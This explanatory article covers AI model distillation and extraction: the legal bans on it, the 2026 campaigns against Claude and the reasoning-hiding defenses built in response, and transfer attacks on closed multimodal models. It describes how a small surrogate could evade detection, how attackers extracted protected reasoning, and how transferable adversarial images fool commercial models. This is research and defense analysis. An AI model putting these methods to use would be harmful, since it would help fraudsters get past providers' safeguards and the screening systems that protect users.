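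Competition law is another obstacle, because a company that forbids its customers to compete with it risks an antitrust challenge. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to do worse in court than rules against harmful uses, some of which may be enforceable. They also doubt that providers could rely instead on the federal laws against computer hacking and breaking digital locks. If they are right, a provider that could identify the fraudster would do better to rely on its rule against fraud than on its ban on distillation. The broader bans that also cover models that don't compete may be less open to the antitrust objection, but the copyright objection still applies to them.

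Others disagree about whether distillation is wrong at all. Melissa Holyoak, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, said in February 2025 that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on outputs in breach of OpenAI's policies. According to a legal blog post, *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, there is no obvious reason to treat probing a public AI service with prompts as a special case. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, propose that lawmakers void problematic terms in AI contracts generally and penalize companies that include many unenforceable ones.

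Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid, and they advise developers to rely more on technical measures. A statute could bind people who never accepted any terms, and it wouldn't depend on who owns the outputs. Lawmakers have sometimes relied on contracts instead. For example, California's AI Transparency Act, which doesn't concern distillation, requires providers' licences to say that licensees must preserve the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. Providers must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has breached this term. A statute against distillation might strengthen a provider's case against a rival, but it would do little more to deter fraudsters, because fraud is already a crime.

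### What the bans cost researchers

Researchers need surrogates to find out how well these attacks work. Wallace and colleagues, for example, had to imitate Google's translation service to measure how much extraction helped an attacker. Training that imitation would probably breach Google's current general terms, since a machine translation is arguably AI-generated content. Researchers can still extract models they trained themselves, but such tests don't show how well a commercial service would resist an attack.

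Henderson and Lemley write that some providers have used their terms to intimidate researchers who look for weaknesses. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, had a clause warning users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, it would "come find You" and collect the money. At the time, researchers were testing whether image models could reproduce copyrighted material. Midjourney removed the clause after the researchers objected.

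*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers for testing their models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts for it. Without the second promise, a researcher who is never sued could still lose months of work if an automatic system closes the account halfway through an experiment. Longpre and colleagues consider the companies' own researcher access programs a poor substitute, partly because a company can favour friendly researchers when it chooses who may study its model.

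Anthropic's and Google's terms allow research mostly by permission. Google allows jailbreaking and adversarial prompting as part of its own safety and bug testing programs. Anthropic allows security research that the owner of a system has authorized, and people whose work triggers its cybersecurity safeguards can apply for adjusted access. Neither exception mentions training a model on the outputs. A researcher who wanted to extract a surrogate and then test its adversarial examples on the original might therefore need permission for both steps. OpenAI's business agreement has no research exception to its ban on model extraction, though its exception for classifiers might cover a private classifier built for a study.

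Researchers can get permission most easily for work that the provider welcomes. The provider may not welcome a study showing that its defenses against extraction don't stop adversarial attacks. A narrow safe harbor could protect such a study without letting rivals distill the model. For example, it could cover researchers who limit their queries, keep the surrogate private, delete it afterwards and report their findings to the provider first. A fraudster could claim to be a researcher, but would then have to register under a real name and hand over results.

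### An unconfirmed accusation

Enforcing these bans may also harm ordinary customers. On November 24, 2026, an anonymous user of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, wrote that Anthropic had accused the user's company of collecting Claude's answers to train its own model, and had given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The user said that the company trains no models, and suspected that the accusation came from its automated tests, which run the same benchmark questions every time the company changes its AI settings.

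Nobody has confirmed this account. Cornelißen points out that the user didn't publish Anthropic's message or return to the discussion, and that Anthropic had made no public comment by November 26. The account is plausible, though, because a regression test automatically sends many similar queries and stores the answers, much as an extraction attempt does. One of Khilar's detectors failed to distinguish benchmark runs from extraction.

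Anthropic's contract would allow most of what the user described. Under the commercial terms, customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how they use the service, and Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes they are breaking the rules. It is unclear whether 24 hours is reasonable. A company can't easily prove that it has not trained a model, since it can show only what it did. Cornelißen suggests keeping separate API keys for testing and production and logging the purpose of each batch of queries.

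Several people in the discussion suspected that someone had stolen the company's API key. If so, the company would have to account for queries whose answers went to the thief, because Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts.

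## What the 2026 anti-distillation systems protect

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google back their contracts with technical defenses, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI greatly strengthened theirs. The companies designed these defenses to stop rival laboratories from collecting a model's output in bulk and training competing models on it. A fraudster who wants a small private surrogate needs far less output, and may not need the part that the companies guard most closely.

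### The campaigns behind the defenses

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The laboratories mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which produces scores that can be used to train another model.

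The average account made only about 670 exchanges, so counting one account's queries would have revealed little. Anthropic also looks for groups of accounts that act together. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic describes the typical sign of distillation as a prompt that arrives tens of thousands of times in slightly different versions, from hundreds of linked accounts, always aimed at the same narrow ability.

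OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns. In April, Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that all three companies had found that the campaigns breached their terms because they were meant to train competing models. Google had already stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that it likely did so because it feared distillation.

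In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and described distillation as the core of those companies' development strategy. They advised American providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for traffic on the scale of a large business, and to share their findings with each other. They also recommended that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the collected data less useful.

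All of this advice assumes an attacker who needs a lot of data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its makers can obtain from the original model. The Forum counts the original model's written reasoning among the most urgent concerns.

### Hiding the reasoning

Current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning contains steps that the final answer leaves out, so it makes better training material than the answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

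Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured how much a student model gains from the full reasoning. Anthropic trained one student on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries, then tested both on fixing real software bugs, as 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. OpenAI ran a similar comparison on coding and defensive security work and tested the students on two cybersecurity benchmarks. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports the scores. It also gives results from before and after a light round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers.

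| Test | Student of summaries | Student of full reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, SWE-bench Verified | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI, ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| OpenAI, ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI, SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI, SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

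The OpenAI scores in the table are for students that could use about 520,000 tokens (pieces of words) to reason. When OpenAI limited them to about 16,000 after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench than the one trained on full reasoning, 18.0 percent to 13.6 percent. Full reasoning seems most useful to someone building a powerful model that will think for a long time.

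Both companies now work hard to keep the reasoning from leaking. A customer's program normally sends the whole earlier conversation back with each new message, along with Claude's reasoning in encrypted form. Some distillers found that they could get Claude to reveal the encrypted reasoning by changing the earlier conversation. To prevent this, the API returns an error unless the encrypted reasoning comes back with the conversation that produced it, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several slightly older models, it applies only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026. On some models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it.

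Anthropic also runs classifiers that detect attempts to extract the reasoning. 许 reports that the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack, and that it now charges for the requests it blocks. Honest developers may have to rewrite programs that shorten or edit earlier messages, because the defenses can stop those programs from working. Anthropic has also lost money by turning away paying distillers whose traffic came to trillions of tokens.

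Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that, by October, distillers were harvesting 90 to 99 percent less data than before. "Data" here means reasoning, and a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. The figure can include only extraction that Anthropic recognised, and it doesn't show how many ordinary answers distillers still collected.

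OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an operation that began in early July and got the company's models to reproduce protected reasoning without breaking the encryption. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes OpenAI's defenses. The company trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, checks inputs and outputs with classifiers, and closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

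OpenAI tested these defenses with AI attackers that could change tactics as they saw the models' responses. 日本時事新聞 reports that attempts to extract the model's reasoning about an earlier question succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defenses, and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For the current question, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. The model changed along with the defenses, so the new defenses may not account for the whole drop. This test was harder than those most output defenses for classifiers have faced, because the attackers adapted. OpenAI did not report how often the defenses blocked honest requests by mistake.

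### Whether summaries give away too much

Hiding a model's reasoning may not be worthwhile, even if it is hidden well. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually test a student model right after distillation, whereas a serious competitor would keep training it. They used the summaries and answers that the APIs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 return to any customer. After reinforcement learning, students trained on material derived from these summaries improved about as much as students trained on full reasoning.

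OpenAI's comparison included reinforcement learning, and the student trained on full reasoning stayed 8 to 10 points ahead at the largest reasoning budget. Both findings may be right. Javaheri and colleagues used small students and mathematics problems, and processed the summaries before training on them. OpenAI used cybersecurity tasks and only a light round of reinforcement learning. After that round, the gap had grown on one benchmark and shrunk on the other.

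The dispute matters less for adversarial attacks than it seems, because both sides measure how capable the student becomes. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, which makes a student better at its task without making it more like the target. A competitor can use it to repair a damaged student, but it might not help an attacker whose surrogate has learned the wrong gradients, and might even make the surrogate less like the target.

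### Antidistillation sampling

A provider that wants to show its model's reasoning can try to make the text harmful to train other models on. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this as the model writes. A language model produces text one token at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. Many of these choices make little difference to the reader, and the method steers them towards the tokens that most impair a student model trained on the text.

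To find those options, the provider uses a stand-in for the student, since it doesn't know what model the distiller will train. It takes the stand-in's weights θ, works out the direction *g* in which changing them would most increase its errors on, say, mathematics problems, and makes a second copy moved a tiny step *h* in that direction. The second copy is slightly worse at mathematics. For each possible next token *w*, the provider compares how likely the two copies find it:

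Δ(*w*) = [log *p*(*w*; θ + *hg*) − log *p*(*w*; θ)] / *h*

A token that the worse copy finds more likely gets a positive score. Training on it would pull a student towards the worse copy. The provider then draws the next token with probability proportional to

*p*(*w*) · exp(λ Δ(*w*))

where *p*(*w*) is now the target's own probability and λ sets the strength of the poison. (This leaves out the temperature setting.) The provider computes *g* only once, so the extra work for each token is one run of each copy of the stand-in.

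Suppose the target would continue its reasoning with "so" 60 percent of the time and "thus" 40 percent, and that λΔ is −0.5 for "so" and 1 for "thus". Multiplying each probability by exp(λΔ) gives weights of 0.60 × 0.61 = 0.36 for "so" and 0.40 × 2.72 = 1.09 for "thus". After normalization, the target writes "thus" 75 percent of the time. The reader loses nothing, but the small effects on the student add up over thousands of tokens.

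Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, using a student from a different model family than the stand-in. They compared it with making the target's text more random. To push students below their accuracy before distillation, the added randomness had to cut the target's own accuracy to 20 percent, whereas with antidistillation sampling the target could still solve 70 percent of the problems. In a talk also titled *Antidistillation Sampling*, one of the researchers described a milder setting where the target solved 80 percent and student accuracy fell from 62 to about 45 percent. The text was mostly sensible, but computer code appeared in problems about children's pocket money.

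Libon and colleagues report a similar tradeoff in their own tests, with a 20 percent loss of accuracy for the target and roughly 40 percent for the student. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10 percent relative loss would probably be too much for a commercial service. They tried poison at strengths that reduced the target's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 percent, and found that reinforcement learning almost completely repaired students trained on the two milder versions. The strongest did lasting damage, but that student was learning from a target that had lost most of its accuracy.

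Two successors from 2026, *ADS-C* (for classifiers) and *Antidistillation is Cheap* (for the style of answers), still have the basic limitation that the method needs text that can be changed harmlessly.

A one-word verdict has no such room. Suppose the language model that screens listings for scams is 98 percent sure that one of them is a scam, and the provider applies the same scores as before, −0.5 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one. The chance of a wrong verdict rises from 2 percent to 8. The extra errors directly harm the honest marketplace, while 92 percent of the fraudster's labels are still correct. Stronger poison would corrupt more of the fraudster's labels, but it would also harm the marketplace more.

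The method could in principle target adversarial attacks. Savani and colleagues note that the provider can choose *g* to damage any student ability it can measure, and a provider could measure how well the stand-in's input gradients match the target's. Their experiments targeted only mathematical ability.

### What a surrogate for an attack needs

A fraudster who wants to get past the marketplace's screening asks the model whether each listing is a scam and saves the answers. Someone who wants to mislead an image-reading model saves short descriptions of images. Neither has to ask for reasoning, so the extraction classifiers have nothing to recognise. The attacks on text and image classifiers through extracted surrogates all used labels or probabilities, and the attack on translation services used plain translations.

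Seeing a model's reasoning could still help an attacker build a better surrogate. The reasoning might show that the model was uncertain about a listing, and which phrase decided the verdict. A verdict alone hides this, much as a label alone hides how close an input is to the decision boundary. Returning only labels reduced transfer in the experiments with text classifiers, so by analogy, hiding the reasoning also gives some protection against adversarial attacks.

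How much these systems protect depends on what the customer can see instead of the model's reasoning. A summary of the reasoning may well include the phrase that decided the verdict. The marketplace may also have to tell a seller why the model rejected a listing, so it has a good reason to ask for an explanation. OpenAI trains its models to keep answering ordinary requests of this kind, so the fraudster can ask too. A surrogate could learn from the explanation even if it doesn't match how the model reached its verdict.

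### Sixteen million exchanges and 7,098 queries

He and colleagues needed 7,098 queries for their smallest extraction, which copied a classifier of blog posts. The campaigns Anthropic described in February used more than 2,000 times as many queries. The table lists both with other query budgets.

| What the queries were for | Queries or exchanges |
| --- | --- |
| Surrogate of a digit classifier hosted by Amazon (Papernot and colleagues) | 800 |
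| Surrogate of a blog classifier (He and colleagues) | 7,098 |
| Surrogates of label-only image classifiers (Oliynyk and colleagues) | Up to 45,000 |
| DeepSeek's campaign against Claude | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI's campaign against Claude | Over 3.4 million |
| Imitations of translation services (Wallace and colleagues) | About 4.5 million |
| MiniMax's campaign against Claude | Over 13 million |

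At Anthropic's average of 670 exchanges per account, eleven accounts could have made all the queries for the blog classifier. A single account making them in one day would send about five a minute, well below the large-business traffic that the federal advisory lists as a warning sign. The fraudster would ask the same question about one listing after another, but so would any honest marketplace that screens its listings.

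Anthropic's 99 percent reduction applies to reasoning. Even if a defense removed 99 percent of all 16 million exchanges, the remaining 160,000 would be a poor basis for a competing model but still more than 20 times what the blog classifier's surrogate needed.

The comparison exaggerates the attacker's advantage, though, because the tasks are so different. He and colleagues copied a model that sorted blog posts by topic. The three laboratories wanted the abilities of a general assistant, and one exchange in such a campaign may contain a long piece of programming. The blog surrogate also started from the same public model as its target, BERT. Nobody outside Anthropic can start from the model underneath Claude, and in He and colleagues' news-sorting experiment, transfer was noticeably lower when the surrogate and target started from different models.

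The translation services are a better guide to how many queries a richer task requires. Imitating them took millions of sentences, about as many queries as Moonshot's whole campaign. An image-reading model may be even harder to imitate well enough for an attack. Its description of a photograph reveals little about how it would respond to small changes in thousands of pixels, so an attacker might need many descriptions to learn as much as a few probabilities would have shown. An attacker who needs a surrogate that good would have to collect answers on a scale that the new systems can detect.

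But the attacker doesn't have to imitate the whole model. The fraudster needs a surrogate that behaves like the target on scam listings, a yes-or-no task that is more like sorting blog posts than programming. Building a narrow surrogate of a 2026 language model could take anywhere from a few thousand to a few million queries, though the lower end seems more likely for simple yes-or-no screening.

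### How the systems might hinder a small campaign

Some of the defenses also apply to a small campaign. Any attacker needs an account, and Anthropic says it has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which distillers had used to gain access. An early ban could also leave an attacker with too few answers. If Anthropic closed the fraudster's account after two hours, as it has done with some distillers, five queries a minute would have yielded about 600 answers, fewer than even the 2016 attack on Amazon's digit classifier used.

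There is evidence that providers can detect attackers who each make few requests. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's systems received 16,000 requests on July 24 and 25 in the campaign to extract its hidden reasoning. These came from more than 4,000 users, or about four requests each, yet OpenAI still linked them. However, their content made them stand out, because ordinary customers seldom try to extract encrypted reasoning. Questions about scam listings do not stand out in this way.

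DeepSeek's grading tasks are closer to what an attacker would send, because a grade is a short answer, much like a label. Anthropic still detected the campaign, but it relied partly on the shared payments and timing of many accounts, and the campaign was about 20 times the size of the blog classifier's extraction. If a fraudster used a single account, Anthropic would have only the prompts as evidence.

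Altering responses, as the federal agencies recommend, would work against a small surrogate if the provider had already identified the attacker, because it could then return wrong verdicts without misleading honest customers. But the attacker might notice. The agencies say that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such measures, and a fraudster could compare some of the verdicts with listings whose status is obvious.

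Altering a legitimate customer's responses would also do more harm than a mistaken block. A marketplace that gets an error message can complain, but one that gets subtly altered verdicts would unknowingly go on approving scams. If a provider altered responses as often as Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag requests, up to 0.1 percent of the time, a marketplace that screens a million listings could receive as many as 1,000 false verdicts. Providers might reasonably alter responses only for accounts they are nearly certain are attackers, and a small campaign seldom produces that much evidence.

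What the systems protect may differ even more from what an attacker needs for jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues made a surrogate more similar to its target by training it on the target's answers to harmless questions, and jailbreaks then transferred better. Filtering out requests for hidden reasoning would not stop this method. The researchers' targets had public weights, so it is uncertain how many answers an attacker would need to get the same effect with Claude or GPT-6.2.

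Anthropic and OpenAI have published the amounts of reasoning extracted under these systems, student models' test scores and accounts closed. Anthropic has also published false positives. Savani, Javaheri and their colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics. None of these figures is a transfer rate. To measure one, a provider could use a narrow task, such as screening listings, and compare how often attacks transfer from surrogates trained on defended answers, on undefended answers and on none of its model's answers.

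## Attacks that use public models instead of a copy

Even if a defense stopped extraction completely, some attacks built on public models would still work against the target, because models that learned the same task share some weaknesses. For example, two road-sign classifiers probably both rely on a sign's colour and outline, so a change to those features that makes one misclassify the sign often has the same effect on the other.

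### How well public models work as surrogates

Sitawarin and colleagues collected 24 public models for each of three standard image collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They ran 11 attack methods on every model, for a total of 264 combinations per collection. Against a target with no defense, the most successful combination reduced accuracy to zero on all three collections. An attacker who finds that combination and will accept any wrong answer gains nothing from extraction.

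A typical attack is weaker. Fenaux and colleagues tested nine attacks across their 181 models. When neither the surrogate nor the target had a defense against adversarial examples, the attacks raised the target's error rate by an average of 71 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 33 points on ImageNet. The baseline transfer for an ImageNet classifier could therefore be moderate or total, depending on how well the attacker chooses the surrogate and the method.

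Sitawarin and colleagues also compared the changes that different attacks made to the same CIFAR-10 image. For adversarially trained surrogates, the average cosine similarity between two such changes was about 0.23. Two random changes to an image of 3,072 numbers would typically have a cosine similarity within 0.02 of zero. Some of the similarity comes from pairs of attacks on the same surrogate, but the result is consistent with separately trained models sharing weaknesses.

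Multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures, may also share a component, since many of them use a public image encoder such as CLIP. *Grounding-Driven Attack* crafted images on one version of CLIP and counted an attack as successful when a multimodal model gave a description that no longer fitted the original picture. The attack succeeded 99.8 percent of the time on OpenFlamingo, which contains that version of CLIP, and 33.2 percent on Kimi-VL, which has a different encoder. But it succeeded only 55.4 percent of the time on LLaVA, which contains the same CLIP encoder as OpenFlamingo, so a shared encoder doesn't guarantee success. When the surrogate was DINOv2, a quite different encoder, the rate on LLaVA fell to 19.6 percent.

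### Attacks on closed multimodal models

Yuan and colleagues slightly altered one photograph until three versions of CLIP encoded it and a second photograph as similar numbers, so that commercial models would describe the first as if it were the second. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used three versions of CLIP, along with DINOv2 and a small public multimodal model, for the same kind of attack.

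Both studies used 1,000 pairs of photographs and allowed changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value, about 6 percent of the brightness range. The target described the altered photograph and the second photograph, and GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack succeeded if the score was about 0.5 or higher, which roughly means both descriptions had the same main subject. The table gives the share of pairs for which the attack succeeded.

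| Target | Yuan and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | – | 55.7% to 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 81.2% |

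Both studies ran the same older attack on GPT-5.4, and it succeeded about 38 percent of the time in each, so their results are roughly comparable. The rise from 44.5 to 67.2 percent on that model suggests that baseline transfer increases as attack methods improve. Better methods might also improve attacks built on a copy, so the gap between those attacks and the baseline won't necessarily shrink.

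*Grounding-Driven Attack* had an easier goal, since any wrong description counted as a success. Its changes to the picture averaged at most 8/255, but could be larger in the parts that mattered most to the caption. With three versions of CLIP as surrogates, the attack succeeded on GPT-5.4 81.7 percent of the time, on GPT-4o 80.0 percent and on Gemini 2.0 Flash 66.8 percent. Another AI model judged whether each description fitted the original picture. On 100 examples, pairs of such judges agreed about 90 percent of the time.

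### Where the attacks did poorly

These rates depend on using several surrogates together. With only one version of CLIP, the attack by Yuan and colleagues succeeded 6 percent of the time on GPT-5.4, 14 percent on Gemini 3 Flash and 23 percent on Claude Opus 4.6. *Grounding-Driven Attack* reports success rates of only 16.6 percent on GPT-4o and 12.4 percent on Gemini 2.0 Flash for a simpler version of its attack, which used one encoder and didn't vary the images during crafting. Two older methods that Jia and colleagues tested on commercial models succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on average, even with all five surrogates.

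The size of the allowed change matters just as much. Yuan and colleagues averaged success rates for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 100 pairs. The average was 60 percent at the usual limit of 16/255, 28 percent at 8/255 and 4 percent at 4/255. Doubling the usual limit to 32/255 raised it to 80 percent but made the changes easier for people to notice.

Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded on Gemma 3 only 28 percent of the time, compared with 57 to 87 percent on the other five models with public weights. Even 28 percent may be too high, because four weak attacks that almost never worked on any other target scored 9 to 16 percent on Gemma 3. Some of its descriptions may therefore have matched for reasons unrelated to the attack.

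A stricter definition of success lowers the rates sharply:

| Minimum similarity score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

The attacks can therefore often change the apparent subject of a picture, but they seldom produce the exact description an attacker might want.

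### A wrong description is not a safety failure

In both targeted studies, the researchers asked the models only to describe images. A model that mistakes a dog for a clock tower hasn't given dangerous instructions or ignored its safety training, so a high success rate in these studies is weak evidence of how often a picture crafted on public encoders would work as a jailbreak. Yuan and colleagues say that they don't know whether their results extend to answering questions about a picture or to longer conversations, and that they didn't design their method for screenshots full of text.

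A wrong description can still do harm if someone acts on it. If the online marketplace that screens its listings for scams also used a multimodal model to check product photographs, a seller might get a banned item through. Letting the model reason before it answers would probably not prevent this. Yuan and colleagues found that turning on extended reasoning changed the attack's success rates by less than 3 points on all three models they tested, presumably because the encoder had already misread the picture before the reasoning began.

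*Grounding-Driven Attack* also tested its attack on a medical task in which GPT-4.1 sorted 100 chest X-rays into four diagnoses. The attack succeeded on 61 of them. The paper counts any wrong diagnosis as a success but gives no error rate for the unaltered X-rays. A general-purpose model may often confuse COVID-19 with other lung problems even without an attack, so the attack could have caused far fewer than 61 errors.

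### What baseline transfer means for a defender

Extraction can raise the success rate by at most the share of attacks that fail with public models. On Claude Opus 5, public models already succeeded on 75.6 percent of pairs, so attacks built on a copy could succeed on at most another 24.4 percent. Nobody has measured how much of that a copy would add. A copy could add much more for an attacker who needs a nearly identical description, because public models achieved that on only 12.1 percent of pairs with Claude Opus 4.6. For the same provider, preventing extraction could therefore bring a small or a large benefit, depending on what the attacker needs.

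How much a defense against extraction helps also depends on the task. Suppose that attacks built on public classifiers fool the road-sign service 70 percent of the time, and attacks built on an extracted surrogate fool it 80 percent of the time. A perfect defense against extraction would lower the success rate by 10 points. Now suppose that a bank's fraud detector has no public equivalent, and that attacks on it succeed 5 percent of the time with the best model an outsider can build and 50 percent of the time with an extracted surrogate. The same defense would lower the rate by 45 points. Google's translation service was closer to the second case, since attacks built on an independent model seldom transferred to it.

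A task is private in this sense only if outsiders lack both labelled data and a ready-made model. The poor results with mismatched encoders suggest that an unusual design may also lower the baseline. Defenses against extraction might therefore be more worthwhile for a provider that builds its own image encoder instead of reusing CLIP.

### Making the target harder to fool

Where baseline transfer is high, a provider has to change the target model itself, for example through adversarial training. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, attacks from undefended surrogates raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 2.5 percentage points on average, compared with 71 points for undefended models. But without an attack, the defended models had a higher error rate, 12.3 percent compared with 6.0 percent for the undefended models.

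Surrogates that also had a defense raised the error rate of defended targets by 8.1 points. Hiding the defense could deny attackers this advantage, but Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate that knowing about the defense lets an attacker increase the error rate by less than half a percentage point on average. A defense helps the target so much that attackers can probably assume it has one.

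Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef to avoid most of the loss of accuracy. It trains the target only against adversarial examples crafted on public models, which the provider can download and attack in advance, whereas ordinary adversarial training prepares the target for an attacker who knows its weights. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and under the most successful of the 264 combinations.

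| Target | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef used only three or four public models and one simple attack method in training. Sitawarin and colleagues grouped the public models by how their developers had trained them, for example normally or to handle blurred and noisy images, and took one from each group. Leaving out the model trained for blurred and noisy images lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack by about 32 points, while using all 24 public models gained only about 1 point. The defense also held up well against combinations of public model and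 attack method that were not used in training. The strongest of these lowered accuracy by less than 2 points more than those used in training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by 7.6 points more on ImageNet.

The protection is narrow, however. An attacker with the weights can still reduce a PubDef model's accuracy to zero. An attacker who sends 1,000 variants of each image can reduce it to 8.8 percent on CIFAR-10, whereas the adversarially trained model keeps 67.3 percent. Adding slight random noise raised PubDef's accuracy against this second attack to 75.6 percent, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 96.1 to 92.6 percent.

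Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could train a private surrogate on data labeled by the target and perhaps bypass PubDef. Preventing extraction could therefore help a provider that uses PubDef more than one with no defense. Attacks built on public models can make the protected CIFAR-10 classifier wrong only 11.4 percent of the time, but attacks built on a nearly exact copy could make it wrong almost always. The success rate with an ordinary surrogate would be somewhere between the two, but Sitawarin and colleagues didn't test one.

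### Filtering the images

A provider can also clean each image before its model processes it, which requires no retraining. Jia and colleagues tried six such filters on 100 pairs with six commercial models. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 85.5 percent of the time, and JPEG compression lowered this only to 80.3 percent. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5 percent. DISCO, a neural network trained to remove adversarial changes, lowered it to 58.7 percent. On the full set of 1,000 pairs, the unfiltered attack succeeded only 75.0 percent of the time, so the filtered rates for these 100 pairs are probably somewhat high as well.

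A light blur worked much better against the attack by Yuan and colleagues. With the blur, the attack succeeded 3 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 (compared with 43 percent unfiltered), 22 percent on Gemini 3 Flash (55 percent unfiltered) and 29 percent on Claude Opus 4.6 (82 percent unfiltered). The unfiltered rates come from their tests on 100 pairs. Trimming the edges of the picture did nothing to stop the attack.

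Neither group of attackers adapted to the filters. An attacker who expected a blur could craft images that survive it, so the blur's good results may not last. The studies also did not measure the filters' effect on ordinary photographs. A blur that defeats an adversarial example may also make a small label or distant sign unreadable, and a provider would need to know how often this happens before blurring every customer's pictures.

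### Copies of adversarially trained models

Adversarial training can make extraction easier. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (*Careful What You Wish For*, 2022) extracted ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers of digits, house numbers and small colour photographs. Their attacker queried each target with unrelated images and trained a surrogate of a different design on the probabilities the target returned. For house numbers, they compared one ordinary target with eight adversarially trained ones.

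| Queries | Accuracy of the ordinary target's copy | Average accuracy of the eight other copies | Best of the eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15,000 | 57.2% | 61.9% | 65.4% |
| 25,000 | 71.7% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| 50,000 | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.8% |

(Two of the eight have identical figures at the smaller budgets, probably by mistake, so the averages are approximate.)

The advantage that adversarial training gives an attacker shrinks as the number of queries grows, so it mostly helps an attacker whom the provider stops early. Agreement with the target followed the same pattern. By contrast, Jiang, Li and colleagues found that adversarial training forced attackers to send more queries. The two studies used different defenses and attacks, and neither settles whether adversarial training helps or hinders attackers.

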